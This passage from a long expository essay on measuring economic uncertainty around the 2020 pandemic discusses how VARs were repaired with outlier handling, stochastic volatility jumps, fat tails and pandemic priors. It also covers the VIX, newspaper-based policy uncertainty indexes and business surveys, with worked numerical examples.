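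This is roughly what Lenza and Primiceri found when they included March, April and May 2020 as ordinary data. The estimated responses to an unexpected rise in unemployment were explosive and so unreasonable that they did not print them. Ng, with data up to December 2020, found a milder version of the same problem in a VAR with only unemployment and industrial production. In the pre-pandemic data, the effect of an unemployment shock peaked after eight months and then faded slowly. When she included the pandemic months, the effects were generally larger and no longer hump-shaped. Her estimates of earlier shocks also changed. For the decades before 2020, the unemployment shocks estimated with the pandemic data had a correlation of only 0.83 with those estimated without it.

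The damage was less severe in the euro area. Bobeica and Hartwig (2021), in *The COVID-19 shock and challenges for time series models*, added the first three quarters of 2020 to estimates of the Phillips curve, the relationship between inflation and spare capacity in the economy. The estimated effect of spare capacity on inflation shrank by 40 to 50 percent. The effect was already small and the change was not statistically significant, but it was enough to move the inflation forecasts.

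Even with correct weights, a forecast can still be wrong if the last observation is extreme, because the forecast starts from there, as the second paper by Carriero and colleagues explains. In the toy series, an economist who knows that the carry-over is 0.3 and sees a fall of 70 in April will forecast a fall of 21 in May and 6.3 in June. But if the April fall came from a one-time closure of businesses, it may not carry over at all.

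Economists can largely avoid the problem with the weights by leaving out the strange months. Lenza and Primiceri report that dropping March, April and May gave responses very similar to those from their own method. Bobeica and Hartwig found that a larger VAR, with stronger prior assumptions to limit changes in its weights, was also more stable. Some models needed no such adjustment. Altig and colleagues fitted their five-series VARs to data that ran as late as June 2020. In all but one case, the estimated effect of uncertainty on output was larger than in versions ending in December 2019. Its pattern over time hardly changed.

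But leaving out the extreme months makes the model understate uncertainty again. When Lenza and Primiceri dropped the pandemic data and forecast the recovery, the model produced narrow ranges for consumption, as if the months ahead would be as calm as 2019. They conclude that this approach "vastly underestimates uncertainty". A model with stochastic volatility can keep the extreme months. When it attributes a large surprise to higher volatility, it automatically gives that month less influence on the weights, which protects the estimated relationships. However, the standard version then carries the high volatility forward. An economist using these tools in mid-2020 could therefore protect the estimated relationships only by making the range of future outcomes too narrow or too wide.

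### The record of March 2020

The index of Jurado and colleagues reached a record high in March 2020, the month of the outbreak. This seems to contradict much of the argument so far, because it is hard to see how a model of past data could do that if such models can't register a sudden shock.

The estimates fail partly because the value for March 2020 was not available that month. The method estimates each month's value from the whole sample, including later months. Rogers and Xu (2019), in *How Well Does Economic Uncertainty Forecast Economic Activity?*, warn that the one-month index for any date therefore already contains information from the following month. The series in Altig and colleagues' paper runs to April 2020, so its value for March may partly reflect the collapse of employment in April. That value is useful to a historian, but it is not evidence of what the model could have shown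 on 31 March.

Rogers and Xu examined how different the index looks without hindsight. For every month from August 1999 to January 2019, they re-estimated the whole model using the version of the macroeconomic data available at the time, then joined the last value from each run into a real-time index. Jurado and colleagues had found little change in a similar check, but they used revised data throughout. Rogers and Xu's real-time index was much smoother than the original. With both indexes set to 1 in January 2000, the original peaked at nearly 1.8 in the financial crisis, while the real-time version reached only about 1.4.

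Comparing the two peaks exaggerates the difference somewhat, because the real-time index fell between 2000 and 2008 while the original rose. The real-time index therefore started the crisis from a lower point and climbed more than 40 percent from there. Rogers and Xu also had to leave out about a dozen of the original series and start their sample in 1978 instead of 1960, which may account for some of the gap. Still, the comparison suggests that the financial crisis, which the model is supposed to have captured well, looked less exceptional at the time than it does in the published index.

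Hindsight also makes the index look better at forecasting than it is. In its usual form, it was among the best of the seven uncertainty measures that Rogers and Xu tested for predicting output, jobs and other series, but the real-time version did no better than the others. The later journal version, *How Well Does Uncertainty Forecast Economic Activity?* (Xu and Rogers, 2025), puts the real-time index roughly level with the newspaper-based Economic Policy Uncertainty index and attributes the drop in performance to data revisions and the use of future information. However, *Does economic uncertainty predict real activity in real time?* (2025), a study of 15 uncertainty measures in the *International Journal of Forecasting*, found that they help predict how severe bad outcomes could be, even with only the data available at the time.

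Rogers and Xu's real-time index stops a year before the pandemic, so it can't show what a real-time reading for March 2020 would have been. Later versions of the index show how much the estimate depends on choices made after the event. The index's creators first adjusted the averages and standard deviations of the data for the pandemic and added Covid-19 indicators to the predictors. This worked well with the data released in August 2020, but when more months came in, Ng found that it treated too much of the turmoil as predictable and made uncertainty "counter-intuitively low". Ng then tried four other ways of separating the effects of the virus from ordinary economic movements. All four put uncertainty in March and April 2020 at a historical high, and the pandemic became the fourth episode of high uncertainty in the index's history, after three earlier recessions.

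The index's record high holds up under several reasonable recalculations, and the index moved in the right direction, but the size of its rise is less convincing. It had only just passed its 2008 peak, so the VAR that Altig and colleagues built on it predicted almost the same fall in industrial production for 2008 and 2020, about 12 percent. Production actually fell by 17 percent between February and April 2020.

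The index available for download now differs from the one economists debated in 2020. *Uncertainty Data* states that the published series uses one of Ng's four methods, with data on hospitalizations and cases, to exclude the 2020 and 2021 spikes attributable to Covid-19. The page links to earlier versions, but the archive behind the St. Louis Fed's *Macroeconomic Uncertainty Index for United States*, where many researchers would look first, goes back only to February 2023.

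## Outlier, lasting change or new kind of shock

The current published version of the uncertainty index leaves out the 2020 and 2021 spikes that Ng's method attributes to Covid-19. Leaving them out makes sense only if the pandemic differed from the usual economic shocks in kind, not just in size. Every economist who repaired a VAR after March 2020 had to take a position on this question, often without stating it, and that position largely determined how uncertain the economy appeared a year later.

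### Three readings of the same months

Ng sets out three possible explanations for the extreme data. They may be outliers that leave the rest of the model unchanged. The distribution of existing economic shocks may have changed, for example because shocks to spending, credit and hiring have all become larger. Or the data may come from a new shock that earlier data don't contain. Ng takes this last view, because Covid-19 was a health event with economic consequences, so from March 2020 economic shocks alone could no longer account for the economic data.

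Suppose that shocks normally have a standard deviation of 1, that in May 2020 it is 20, and that a forecaster wants the figure for May 2021. If the extreme months were outliers, the answer is 1, or a little more to allow for another extreme month. If the distribution of the existing shocks changed, the answer depends on how long the change lasts. It is 20 if the change is permanent, but only $1+19\times0.8^{12}$, or about 2.3, if the excess shrinks by 20 percent a month. If a new kind of shock arrived, the forecaster has to combine ordinary shocks with shocks from the virus, whose size can't be estimated from earlier economic data. If ordinary shocks have a standard deviation of 1 and shocks from the virus have a standard deviation of, say, 3, the total is $\sqrt{1^2+3^2}$, or about 3.2, and it returns to 1 once vaccines or immunity end the epidemic.

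Each reading has difficulties. Ng reports that the standard way of cleaning outliers still leaves the main factor for output and jobs 13 standard deviations below its mean in March 2020. Some economists would object that extreme values carry information a model should not throw away. In 2020 and 2021, economists had far too little data from after the outbreak to estimate a lasting change in the distribution. Treating the outbreak as a new kind of shock requires data on the virus itself.

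Hendry and Mizon (2014), in *Unpredictability in economic analysis, econometric modeling and forecasting*, similarly distinguish ordinary random variation, unexpected outliers, and unanticipated shifts of the whole distribution. The Oxford Martin School, the research institute where Hendry worked, illustrates the distinction with dice. Three sixes in a row come up about once in 216 tries. Ten in a row come up about once in 60 million, so somebody will eventually roll them, though nobody can know when. A player can calculate both probabilities, but the calculations will be wrong if a cheat has hidden a magnet in the table.

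After ten sixes, the player needs to know whether the cause is luck or a magnet, because another six has a one-in-six chance with a fair die and is almost certain with a magnet. Suppose that one table in a million has a magnet and that the magnet always produces a six. The ten sixes are then about 60 times more likely to come from a magnet than from luck. But if only one table in a billion has a magnet, luck is about 16 times more likely. The conclusion depends on how common the player thought magnets were beforehand. Economists in mid-2020 had no agreed figure for how often the economy's basic relationships change.

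Robert Lucas argued in 1976 that economists should expect such changes, an argument now called the Lucas critique. The weights in a model fitted to past data partly reflect how people behaved under the policies of the time. When policy changes, people adapt, and the old weights no longer describe them. In earlier recessions, people who lost their jobs usually lost income too. In April 2020, payrolls fell by a record amount, yet real personal income rose by about 12 percent, three times the previous record. Carriero and colleagues attribute the rise in income to relief payments from Congress. A link between jobs and income estimated from earlier recessions would have had the wrong sign that month. Many economists responded to Lucas by deriving their models from people's goals and constraints. But these models also fail when the underlying distributions shift, according to *Imperfect Knowledge,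 Unpredictability and the Failures of Modern Macroeconomics*, an essay that builds on Hendry and Mizon's work.

### Repairs that treat the months as outliers

The simplest fix is to drop the extreme months when estimating the model. *Real-Time Forecasting with a (Standard) Mixed-Frequency VAR During a Pandemic* (Schorfheide and Song, 2024) does this with a pre-pandemic VAR of 11 monthly and quarterly US series, changing nothing else. The model forecast poorly in the second quarter of 2020, but after that it did about as well as the median forecast in the Survey of Professional Forecasters.

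A month excluded from the estimation still affects the starting point of the forecast. In the July 2020 version of their paper, Schorfheide and Song describe their outlook as quite pessimistic. Their model implied that the level of economic activity is very persistent, so it forecast a long-lasting loss from the collapse. But output began to grow again in the next quarter.

Other economists keep the months in the data but use a model that can discount them. A VAR with many series has hundreds of weights, too many to estimate reliably from a few decades of data. In a Bayesian VAR, economists therefore start with a prior assumption about the weights and update it with the data. The most common choice, the Minnesota prior, assumes that each series depends mostly on its own recent past and that the other weights are close to zero. *Pandemic Priors* (Cascaldi-Garcia, 2022) extends this prior with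 time dummies, which are separate constants for individual months that can absorb whatever was unusual about them. The extended prior recovers the historical relationships between the series.

In the 2023 version, Cascaldi-Garcia lets the economist choose how freely the dummies absorb the data. If they can take any value, the effect is the same as dropping the month. If the prior holds them at zero, the month counts as ordinary data. The economist can also choose a setting between these two. However, loosely restricted dummies have the same weakness as dropping the months. When Carriero and colleagues gave each month since March 2020 its own loosely restricted dummy, the point forecasts resembled those of their preferred models, but the forecast ranges were much narrower.

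Their own repair allows for rare jumps in volatility. In a standard stochastic volatility model, a surprise is a random draw scaled by a volatility that drifts slowly. Carriero and colleagues multiply it by one more term:

$$e_t=o_t\,\sigma_t\,\varepsilon_t,\qquad o_t=\begin{cases}1 & \text{with probability } 1-p\\ \text{between 2 and 20} & \text{with probability } p\end{cases}$$

The drifting volatility $\sigma_t$ carries over from month to month, but the jump $o_t$ lasts only one month. When a jump occurs, every size between 2 and 20 is equally likely. Each of the 16 monthly US series has its own jumps and its own jump probability $p$. The economists started from a guess of one jump every four years and updated it with data since 1959. The estimated probabilities were 3.2 percent a month for real income, 1.1 percent for payrolls and 0.3 percent for housing starts.

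The possibility of a jump also raises uncertainty in ordinary months. The average of $o_t^2$ over jumps between 2 and 20 is 148. With the jump probability of 0.011 for payrolls, next month's expected variance is $0.989\times1+0.011\times148$, or about 2.6 times the variance without jumps, and the standard deviation is about 1.6 times as large. Under this model the pandemic was an outlier, but forecasters should still allow for other outliers.

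The standard stochastic volatility model put the volatility of payroll growth, measured at an annual rate, below 10 percentage points before the outbreak, at nearly 60 in April 2020 and still at around 20 in September. At each date it projected the current level forward. A version with jumps and fat tails put April volatility higher, at about 90, but attributed most of it to a jump, and the persistent part of volatility never went much above 12. When Carriero and colleagues treated extreme observations as missing data, volatility rose only to about 8. All of these models gave far more sensible forecasts than a VAR with constant variance. Its central forecast for payrolls in May 2020 was a fall of 136 percent at an annual rate, compared with a fall of about 18 percent from the standard stochastic volatility model.

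Fat-tailed distributions are a simpler way to allow for extreme shocks. Bobeica and Hartwig replace the normal distribution in a euro area VAR with Student's t distribution, which makes extreme values more likely. The lower its degrees of freedom, the fatter its tails. They estimate 4.3 degrees of freedom from pre-pandemic data and 3.3 once the data include the first three quarters of 2020. A shock of ten standard deviations would practically never happen under a normal distribution, but with the tails they estimate, its probability is about 0.013 percent, or once in roughly 7,500 quarters.

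This change kept the estimated relationships stable when the pandemic data came in, because the model could treat the extreme values as rare draws. It did not help with their Phillips curves, which are single equations for inflation. Inflation was fairly calm in 2020, so the errors in those equations showed little sign of fat tails, and the extreme values of output and unemployment still distorted the weights.

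Fat tails also do little to improve the measurement of uncertainty. In Bobeica and Hartwig's model, the variance of the shocks is constant and extreme shocks occur independently of one another, so an enormous shock in one quarter barely changes the forecast range for the next. The model thus treats the shock purely as an outlier. In the spring of 2020, this would have implied that the coming months were hardly less predictable than usual.

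### A temporary rise in the size of every shock

Lenza and Primiceri's method fits the reading in which the existing shocks became larger for a time. Their VAR is

$$y_t=C+B_1y_{t-1}+\dots+B_py_{t-p}+s_t\,\varepsilon_t$$

Here $y_t$ is the list of series in month $t$, $C$ holds the constants, and $B_1$ to $B_p$ hold the weights on the previous $p$ months. The shocks $\varepsilon_t$ have a constant variance, and the factor $s_t$ scales all of them together. It equals 1 up to February 2020 and takes three unknown values, $\bar s_0$, $\bar s_1$ and $\bar s_2$, in March, April and May. After that the excess over 1 fades:

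$$s_{t^*+j}=1+(\bar s_2-1)\,\rho^{\,j-2}$$

The date $t^*$ is March 2020, $j$ counts the months since then, and $\rho$ is the share of the excess that remains after each month.

If the economist knows $s_t$, estimation is easy, because dividing every term in the equation by $s_t$ turns the model back into an ordinary VAR. An April error 70 times the normal size then counts as an error of normal size. Two other treatments are special cases of this method, since setting the three factors to 1 treats the pandemic months as ordinary data and setting them to infinity is the same as dropping those months.

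The data up to May 2020 determine the three factors but contain no information about $\rho$, so the decline of 20 percent a month that Lenza and Primiceri assumed comes from a prior for $\rho$ that peaks at 0.8. This assumption doesn't affect the estimated weights, but it determines the width of the forecast ranges after May. To test the result, they forecast consumption, employment and prices, assuming unemployment would follow the June 2020 consensus forecast of a fall to 9 percent by the end of the year. Their model gave a wider range for consumption and a faster rebound than a model that left out the pandemic months.

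In 2020, Lenza and Primiceri wrote that leaving out the pandemic data "vastly underestimates uncertainty". In the published version, *How to estimate a vector autoregression after March 2020* (2022), they wrote only that doing so "may underestimate" it. The weaker wording is easier to defend because, although dropping those months does make the ranges narrower, how much too narrow they were depends on how quickly the shocks returned to normal, which the 2020 data could not show. They still concluded that dropping the months may be acceptable for estimating the model's weights.

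### The virus as a variable of its own

If Covid-19 was a new kind of shock, a model needs data on it. Ng uses monthly US figures for positive tests, hospitalizations and deaths, and measures the shock as the logarithm of the ratio of each month's figure to the previous month's. Recorded positive tests rose from 16 in February 2020 to 196,830 in March, which gives a value of 9.4. The value falls to 1.5 in April and is slightly negative in May, although new cases were still very high. Ng estimates how much of each economic series' movement since March 2020 can be explained by current and past values of this measure. She subtracts that part and estimates the factors, the forecasts and the uncertainty index from the rest.

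In her small VAR of unemployment and industrial production, adding the virus measure brought the responses to an unemployment shock back to those she had found in pre-pandemic data. The correlation between the old and new estimates of earlier unemployment shocks rose from 0.83 to 0.97. The estimated unemployment shock for April 2020 fell from 9.6 to 0.25, so the model attributed almost the whole event to the virus. A Covid shock had much larger but shorter effects than an economic shock. Unemployment returned to normal after about a year, and the effect on industrial production was statistically significant for only two months.

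These results support the new-shock reading, but less strongly than they appear to. Ng's preferred version uses four coefficients per series to explain ten months of pandemic data, and the virus measure has one enormous value, at the outbreak. Such a regression could absorb almost any disturbance that began in March 2020, whether or not the virus caused it directly.

Ng also calculates the index without removing the effect of the virus and calls the difference "covid uncertainty", which was high in March 2020 and had subsided by the end of the year. Separating the two parts is useful for studying ordinary business cycles, but someone who wants to know how uncertain the future was in March 2020 needs both, because British firms worried most about the effects of the virus that spring.

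### How the repaired models compare

Carriero and colleagues compared their models by the probability that each one gave in advance to the next month's data. They summed the logarithms of these probabilities over each period. The table shows each model's total minus that of the standard stochastic volatility model. A difference of 10 means that a model gave the data about 22,000 times as much probability as the standard model did.

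| Period | Rare jumps | Rare jumps and fat tails | Outliers as missing data | Constant variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1975–1984 | +33 | +8 | +17 | −250 |
| 1985–2007 | −10 | −42 | −7 | −385 |
| 2008–2014 | +30 | +22 | −56 | −236 |
| March 2020 – February 2021 | +233 | +225 | −740 | −8,167 |
| of which from July 2020 | −1 | +3 | −66 | −618 |

The models with jumps fit the pandemic best, but their whole advantage came between March and June 2020, and from July they matched the standard model. In the calm years from 1985 to 2007 the standard model did best, because the models with jumps assigned probability to jumps that didn't happen. Treating outliers as missing data did badly in the pandemic because leaving out every extreme month makes forecasts understate the chance of another.

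To check whether a few extreme months of the pandemic decided this comparison, the economists also tested forecasts made before it, between 1975 and 2017. Adding jumps and fat tails hardly changed the accuracy of the point forecasts. It modestly improved the accuracy of the density forecasts at longer horizons, by up to 6 percent a year ahead and up to 15 percent two years ahead.

Hartwig (2022), in *Bayesian VARs and prior calibration in times of COVID-19*, compared fat tails, a common drifting volatility, a combination of the two, and Lenza and Primiceri's method on quarterly US data up to early 2022. The combination fit best, and in it volatility stayed almost flat through the pandemic while the fat tails accounted for the extreme quarters. This favors the outlier reading over a lasting rise in volatility. Models with only a changing volatility gave extremely wide forecast ranges for a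 long time when they used six series, but the ranges returned to a reasonable width with twenty series, many of which soon calmed down.

Hartwig also found that the extreme data distort the Minnesota prior. Economists usually set the prior's strength for each series by how volatile that series has been. Including the pandemic multiplied the volatility estimate for employment by about 6.5, which made the prior on its weights about 42 times tighter. This largely removed the historical links between employment and prices from the model, and even the large model missed the rise in inflation in 2021. Hartwig's remedy is to measure volatility with medians, which a few extreme quarters barely affect.

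The repaired models differed much less in forecast accuracy than in fit. In a test covering only early 2020 to early 2022, the repaired models with twenty series had typical errors of about 4.2 for employment one quarter ahead, compared with 6.4 for the unrepaired model. But a naive forecast of no change had an error of 4.3, and for GDP it beat all the repaired models. The repaired models did better at longer horizons. For consumer prices a year ahead, Lenza and Primiceri's method had an error of 1.6, compared with 4.0 for the naive forecast. Hartwig treats these results as suggestive because the test period is so short.

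More recently, researchers have also examined whether shocks are lopsided. In *Stochastic Volatility-in-mean VARs with Time-Varying Skewness*, Ferreira, Mumtaz and Skoblar (2025) let the balance between good and bad surprises change over time. They conclude that standard stochastic volatility models tend to overstate uncertainty. Their US data begin in 1875 and so include the volatile output of both world wars and the Great Depression, which most VARs leave out. Their model forecast US inflation better than one in which only volatility changes. The evidence for output is mixed. On a score that emphasizes extreme outcomes, their model did better one quarter ahead but much worse two quarters ahead.

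### What the repairs would have shown on 1 March 2020

Economists designed most of these repairs after seeing the data the repairs were meant to handle. Dropping the months, adding dummies for them and rescaling their shocks all require knowing when the disruption began. On 1 March 2020, an economist would have had no month to mark, so any of these methods would have given the same forecast as the unrepaired model.

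Even with the March data, Lenza and Primiceri's method would have given little warning about April. Their prior gives each scaling factor a probability of $1/x$ of being at least $x$. Before the April figures arrived, and unless the economist took some guidance from March, the median scaling factor for April would have been 2, with about a 1.4 percent chance of a value of 70 or more. Bobeica and Hartwig also object that economists have to estimate the speed of the decline from very few observations, especially in quarterly data.

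The jump models don't need a date, but their jump range was set partly in hindsight. When James Stock and Mark Watson introduced these jumps in 2016, the range was 2 to 10 times the normal size. Chan notes that Carriero and colleagues raised the upper limit to 20 because of the pandemic.

Fat tails pass this test best. Bobeica and Hartwig found that euro area data up to the end of 2019 favored them by about 80 points on a logarithmic scale like the one in the table, so an economist would have had good evidence for adopting them before the pandemic. But a model with fat tails would have given an extreme shock the same small probability in March 2020 as in any earlier month.

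The most direct evidence comes from forecasts that Carriero and colleagues computed with data up to January 2020. For most variables, the constant-variance model, the standard stochastic volatility model and the two jump models produced similar forecast ranges, and none of the models would have given any warning on 1 March.

The jump models also gave almost no probability to so many series jumping together, because they treat jumps in different series as independent. If five series each have a 1 percent chance of a jump in a given month, the chance that all five jump at once is one in ten billion. Carriero and colleagues tried a version with a single jump common to all series, but it found virtually no jumps before the pandemic from which to estimate how often they occur. Ng's method would not have helped either, because on 1 March there were no data on how the economy responds to a modern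 pandemic.

Economists who needed a forecast in 2020 therefore brought in information from outside their models. *Forecasting in the Absence of Precedent* (Ho, 2021) surveys these attempts and finds that many of the assumptions behind them were wrong and systematically biased the forecasts. But when Bobeica and Hartwig adjusted the inflation forecasts of a small, unrepaired VAR to match what professional forecasters expected five years ahead, that alone kept the forecasts stable as the pandemic data changed the model's weights.

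### People learn from the same history

Households and firms also have only the past to learn from when they estimate how likely a disaster is. *Scarring Body and Mind* (2020), by Julian Kozlowski, Laura Veldkamp and Venky Venkateswaran, models people who do not know the true odds of an extreme shock and update their estimate whenever they see new data. A single short disaster can therefore change their beliefs for decades.

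Suppose a manager has 70 years of records without a collapse like that of 2020 and estimates the odds by counting. The estimate is zero before the pandemic, one in 71 (1.4 percent a year) just after it, and still one in 81 (1.2 percent) after ten more calm years. If a collapse is ten times the size of a normal yearly shock, a 1.4 percent chance of one raises the standard deviation the manager expects by about 55 percent. The manager may then invest less than before because a new factory has become a riskier bet. Kozlowski and colleagues estimated that such changes in belief would cost the US economy many times more in the long run than the immediate loss of output.

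This argument weakens the case for expecting a quick return to normal, even if the shocks were outliers. Shocks may return to their old size within months while people's estimates of the risk stay higher, and firms act on their estimates. Ng's finding that economic uncertainty was still high at the end of 2020, after output had largely recovered, is consistent with this, but her sample covers only ten months of the pandemic. People may also have drawn a more reassuring lesson from 2020, that governments will replace lost incomes on an enormous scale and that scientists can develop a vaccine within a year. The size of the lasting effect depends on which lesson people gave more weight, and a VAR fitted to output and prices doesn't measure that directly.

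## Measures that record what people expect now

Option prices, news articles, and surveys of managers and professional forecasters reflect expectations that a VAR leaves out. Each also reflects factors other than uncertainty.

### Option prices and the VIX

An option gives its owner the right to buy (a call) or sell (a put) something at a fixed price, the strike, on a future date. Suppose a share index stands at 100 and an investor owns a one-month put with a strike of 90. If the index is equally likely to end the month at 95 or 105, the put is worthless. If it is equally likely to end at 80 or 120, the put pays 10 half the time and is worth about 5. The best forecast is 100 in both cases, so the put is worth more in the second case only because the outcome is more uncertain.

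Traders can convert the price of a single option into a volatility. As Garcia-Castro and Ariño (2026) explain in *I3E Economic Uncertainty Index*, the standard pricing formula needs the level of the index, the strike, the interest rate, the time left and the volatility. Traders can observe all of these except the volatility, so they look for the value that makes the formula match the market price, called the implied volatility. For example, if a one-month call with a strike of 100 on an index at 100 costs 1.52, its implied volatility is 13.3 percent a year, ignoring interest. If the call costs 9.44, its implied volatility is 82.7 percent.

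The VIX combines many options on the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. Cboe, the Chicago exchange that publishes it, uses puts with strikes below the current level of the index and calls with strikes above it. According to Cboe's *VIX Methodology*, these options have more than 23 and less than 37 days left. For each expiry date the exchange computes a variance:

$$\sigma^2=\frac{2}{T}\sum_i\frac{\Delta K_i}{K_i^2}\,e^{RT}Q(K_i)-\frac{1}{T}\left(\frac{F}{K_0}-1\right)^2$$

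Here $Q(K_i)$ is the price of the option with strike $K_i$, $\Delta K_i$ is the gap between neighboring strikes, $T$ is the time to expiry in years, and $e^{RT}$ adjusts for interest. The last term is a small correction, included because $F$, the index level that option prices imply for the expiry date, usually falls slightly above the nearest strike, $K_0$. Cboe interpolates between two expiry dates to get exactly 30 days, takes the square root and multiplies by 100.

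A portfolio of options held in proportion to $1/K_i^2$ has a payout that depends almost entirely on the size of the index's move. If the index changes by a fraction $x$, the portfolio pays $x-\ln(1+x)$, which is close to $x^2/2$ for moderate moves. Twice the payout is therefore roughly the squared move. For a fall of 10 percent it is 0.0107, compared with an exact square of 0.01. The cost of the portfolio is thus the market's price for next month's variance, and calculating it requires no data on past volatility. *Deriving the VIX* (Gundersen, 2023) describes the VIX as the fair price in a 30-day volatility swap, a contract in which one side pays a fixed amount and the other pays according to how volatile the market turns out to be.

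Cboe expresses the result as a percentage per year. If daily moves are independent, their variances add up over time, so the standard deviation for 30 days is the reading multiplied by $\sqrt{30/365}$, or 0.287. The record reading of 16 March 2020 converts to

$$82.7\times\sqrt{30/365}\approx 23.7$$

or about 24 percent. A calm reading of 13.3, from January 2020, converts to about 4 percent. If share returns followed a normal distribution, the March reading would mean about one chance in three that the index would end the month more than 24 percent away from its expected level.

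The VIX is the fastest of the measures because Cboe updates it while the market is open. Its main weakness is that option prices also include a payment for bearing risk. A put that pays out in a crash is a kind of insurance, and people pay more for insurance than they expect to get back.

Andersson and colleagues warn that spikes in measures like the VIX can reflect changes in risk aversion or investor sentiment. Suppose a share index has a 5 percent chance of being at 80 in a month and will otherwise be at 100. Insurance that pays $1 if the index is at 80 has an expected payout of 5 cents. If it sells for that much and options are priced consistently with it, Cboe's formula gives a VIX of about 16. But investors need money most after a crash, so they may pay 8 cents, which puts the VIX at about 20. If they become more fearful and pay 12 cents, the VIX rises to about 25, even though the chance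 of a crash is still 5 percent.

Fear has economic effects of its own, since investors who demand more for bearing risk make it costlier for companies to raise money. This is a good reason to watch the VIX, though not to read it as a pure measure of uncertainty. To correct for this, researchers can estimate how much option prices usually overstate the volatility that follows, and subtract it. Garcia-Castro and Ariño fit a regression that could serve this purpose, predicting realized volatility a month ahead from implied volatility and the past values of both. They then fit a GARCH model to the errors. In their estimates, realized volatility and uncertainty moved closely together during the pandemic, but in 2008 realized volatility rose much more than uncertainty, perhaps because signs of trouble had accumulated since 2007. However, this kind of correction depends on how implied and realized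 volatility were related in the past, so it brings back the reliance on past data that the critics of 2020 wanted to avoid.

The VIX also covers only one market. Garcia-Castro and Ariño's index adds options on government bonds, exchange rates and oil, so trouble in the stock market alone is less likely to dominate it. But it still reflects only what investors in financial markets expect. It can miss the uncertainty of a restaurant owner who does not know whether the kitchen will be open next month, because the restaurant has no traded options and investors pricing S&P 500 options do not need to consider it.

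### Counting words in the news

Newspapers cover a wider range of concerns. *Measuring Economic Policy Uncertainty* (Baker, Bloom and Davis, 2016) builds the EPU index by searching the archives of ten leading US newspapers. An article counts if it contains "uncertain" or "uncertainty", "economic" or "economy", and at least one of six policy terms: "Congress", "deficit", "Federal Reserve", "legislation", "regulation" or "White House". Variants such as "the Fed" also count.

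Newspapers publish more articles in some months than in others, so the economists divide each paper's count by its total number of articles that month. They then divide each paper's series by its standard deviation from 1985 to 2009, so that the papers with the largest swings don't dominate the average. They average the series across papers and rescale the result to a mean of 100 over the same years.

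For example, one newspaper might normally have 0.5 percent of its articles meet the criteria, with a standard deviation of 0.2 points, and another might have 1 percent, with a standard deviation of 0.4 points. Dividing each share by its standard deviation gives both papers a normal score of 2.5. If the shares rise to 1.5 and 2 percent, the scores become 7.5 and 5, which average 6.25, and the index is $100\times6.25/2.5=250$.

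The daily version uses a much larger archive, which held about 1,500 newspapers when Baker, Bloom and Davis wrote and about 2,000 by 2020. Monthly averages of the daily version have a correlation of 0.85 with the ten-paper index. Baker, Bloom and Davis prefer the ten-paper index for comparisons over long periods because papers enter and leave the larger archive.

The daily figure comes out the next morning, but it is very noisy. The *Economic Policy Uncertainty Index for United States* in FRED, the St. Louis Fed's database, was 195 on Friday 4 September 2026, then 648, 710 and 466 on the three days of the Labor Day weekend, and 264 on the Tuesday. Uncertainty probably did not triple overnight. Newspapers usually publish less at weekends, so a handful of articles can change the share a great deal. Altig and colleagues plot weekly averages, which remove most of this noise but delay the signal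 by a few days.

Another index counts posts on Twitter (now X) worldwide that contain some form of both "economic" and "uncertainty". It is weekly and begins in January 2010. The posts don't have to include a policy term, and most of their authors are not journalists, so the index may be closer to what households think. In 2020 it moved much like the newspaper index. However, people who post about the economy are not a representative sample of the public, and the index's short history leaves few earlier episodes for comparison.

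Unlike option prices, text lets economists look up what people were uncertain about. In March 2020, more than 90 percent of the articles that met the Economic Policy Uncertainty (EPU) criteria mentioned Covid-19 or another term for infectious disease.

The main objection to word counts is that they measure attention as well as uncertainty. If a newspaper doubles its coverage of an unchanged dispute in Washington, its count may double too. An article that mentions uncertainty once in passing counts as much as one entirely about it. Nicholas Bloom, one of the index's creators, accepts part of this criticism. In *Uncertainty about Uncertainty*, Ahir, Bloom and Furceri (2025) list changes in language, biased sources and the crudeness of word counts as concerns, and suggest that heavy coverage of US political turmoil may have pushed text measures too high in 2025. Andersson and colleagues note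 that a similar index for trade policy may also rise when a government changes its policy, even though the change may settle a question that had been open for months.

Baker, Bloom and Davis show that their index does not simply follow political news. The partial shutdowns of the US government between November 1995 and January 1996 produced more than 8,000 articles, but fewer than 2 percent mentioned uncertainty and only 1 percent mentioned both uncertainty and the economy. The index showed no large spike. They also found that right-leaning and left-leaning newspapers give very similar indexes.

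In their most extensive check, the economists had teams of students audit 12,000 randomly selected articles, using a 65-page manual to judge whether each one discussed economic policy uncertainty. An index based on the students' judgments had a correlation of 0.86 with the computer's index in quarterly data from 1985 to 2012, and the differences between the two were unrelated to GDP growth. The test slightly favored the computer's index, because the economists had used the same audit to choose its policy terms.

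In *Uncertainty over Uncertainty*, Keith, O'Connor and colleagues (2020) reexamined the audit and found that only 16 percent of the articles had more than one reader. On those, pairs of readers agreed 80 percent of the time, which is moderate for a yes-or-no question, since random guessing would produce agreement about half the time. The researchers then had ten analysts and doctoral students reread 37 of these articles. The new readers matched the original judgments 70 percent of the time when the first readers had been unanimous and 50 percent when they had not. Some of the disagreement therefore seems to come from ambiguity in the articles themselves, though the sample is small.

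Keith and colleagues also point out that the keywords miss other ways of expressing doubt, such as "it remains unclear". When they replaced the keywords with machine-learning classifiers, trained on the students' judgments to pick which articles to count, the new index correlated only weakly with the old one. This is a serious problem for anyone who relies on the exact size of a movement in the index. It is less of a problem for the claim that policy uncertainty was very high in the spring of 2020, when almost any reasonable word list would probably have shown a sharp rise. The audit can't be used to determine how large that rise was, because its articles end years before the pandemic and journalists may have used the keywords differently in 2020.

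### Asking managers for probabilities

Surveys can ask companies about their uncertainty directly. The Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta runs the Survey of Business Uncertainty with economists from Stanford and the University of Chicago, and the Bank of England runs the Decision Maker Panel with Nottingham and Stanford. Staff recruit companies by phone and then question them repeatedly. According to Ahir and colleagues, the American survey now goes to almost 1,000 companies a month and the British one to about 2,500.

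The core question concerns the firm's own sales growth over the next year. Managers write down five possible growth rates, from very bad to very good, and give each a probability. They choose both the rates and the probabilities themselves. Suppose a manager answers as follows:

| Sales growth (percent) | −10 | −2 | 3 | 6 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.1 |

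Multiplying each rate by its probability and adding up gives an expected growth rate of 2.2 percent. The variance is the average squared distance from this figure:

$$0.1(-12.2)^2+0.2(-4.2)^2+0.4(0.8)^2+0.2(3.8)^2+0.1(9.8)^2\approx31.2$$

The square root, about 5.6 percentage points, is the manager's subjective uncertainty. The survey teams average these figures across all the firms, giving larger firms more weight.

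If a lockdown begins the next day and the manager changes the worst case from −10 to −40 percent, expected growth falls to −0.8 percent and subjective uncertainty rises to about 13.6 points. The sales data are still the same, so a GARCH estimate would not change.

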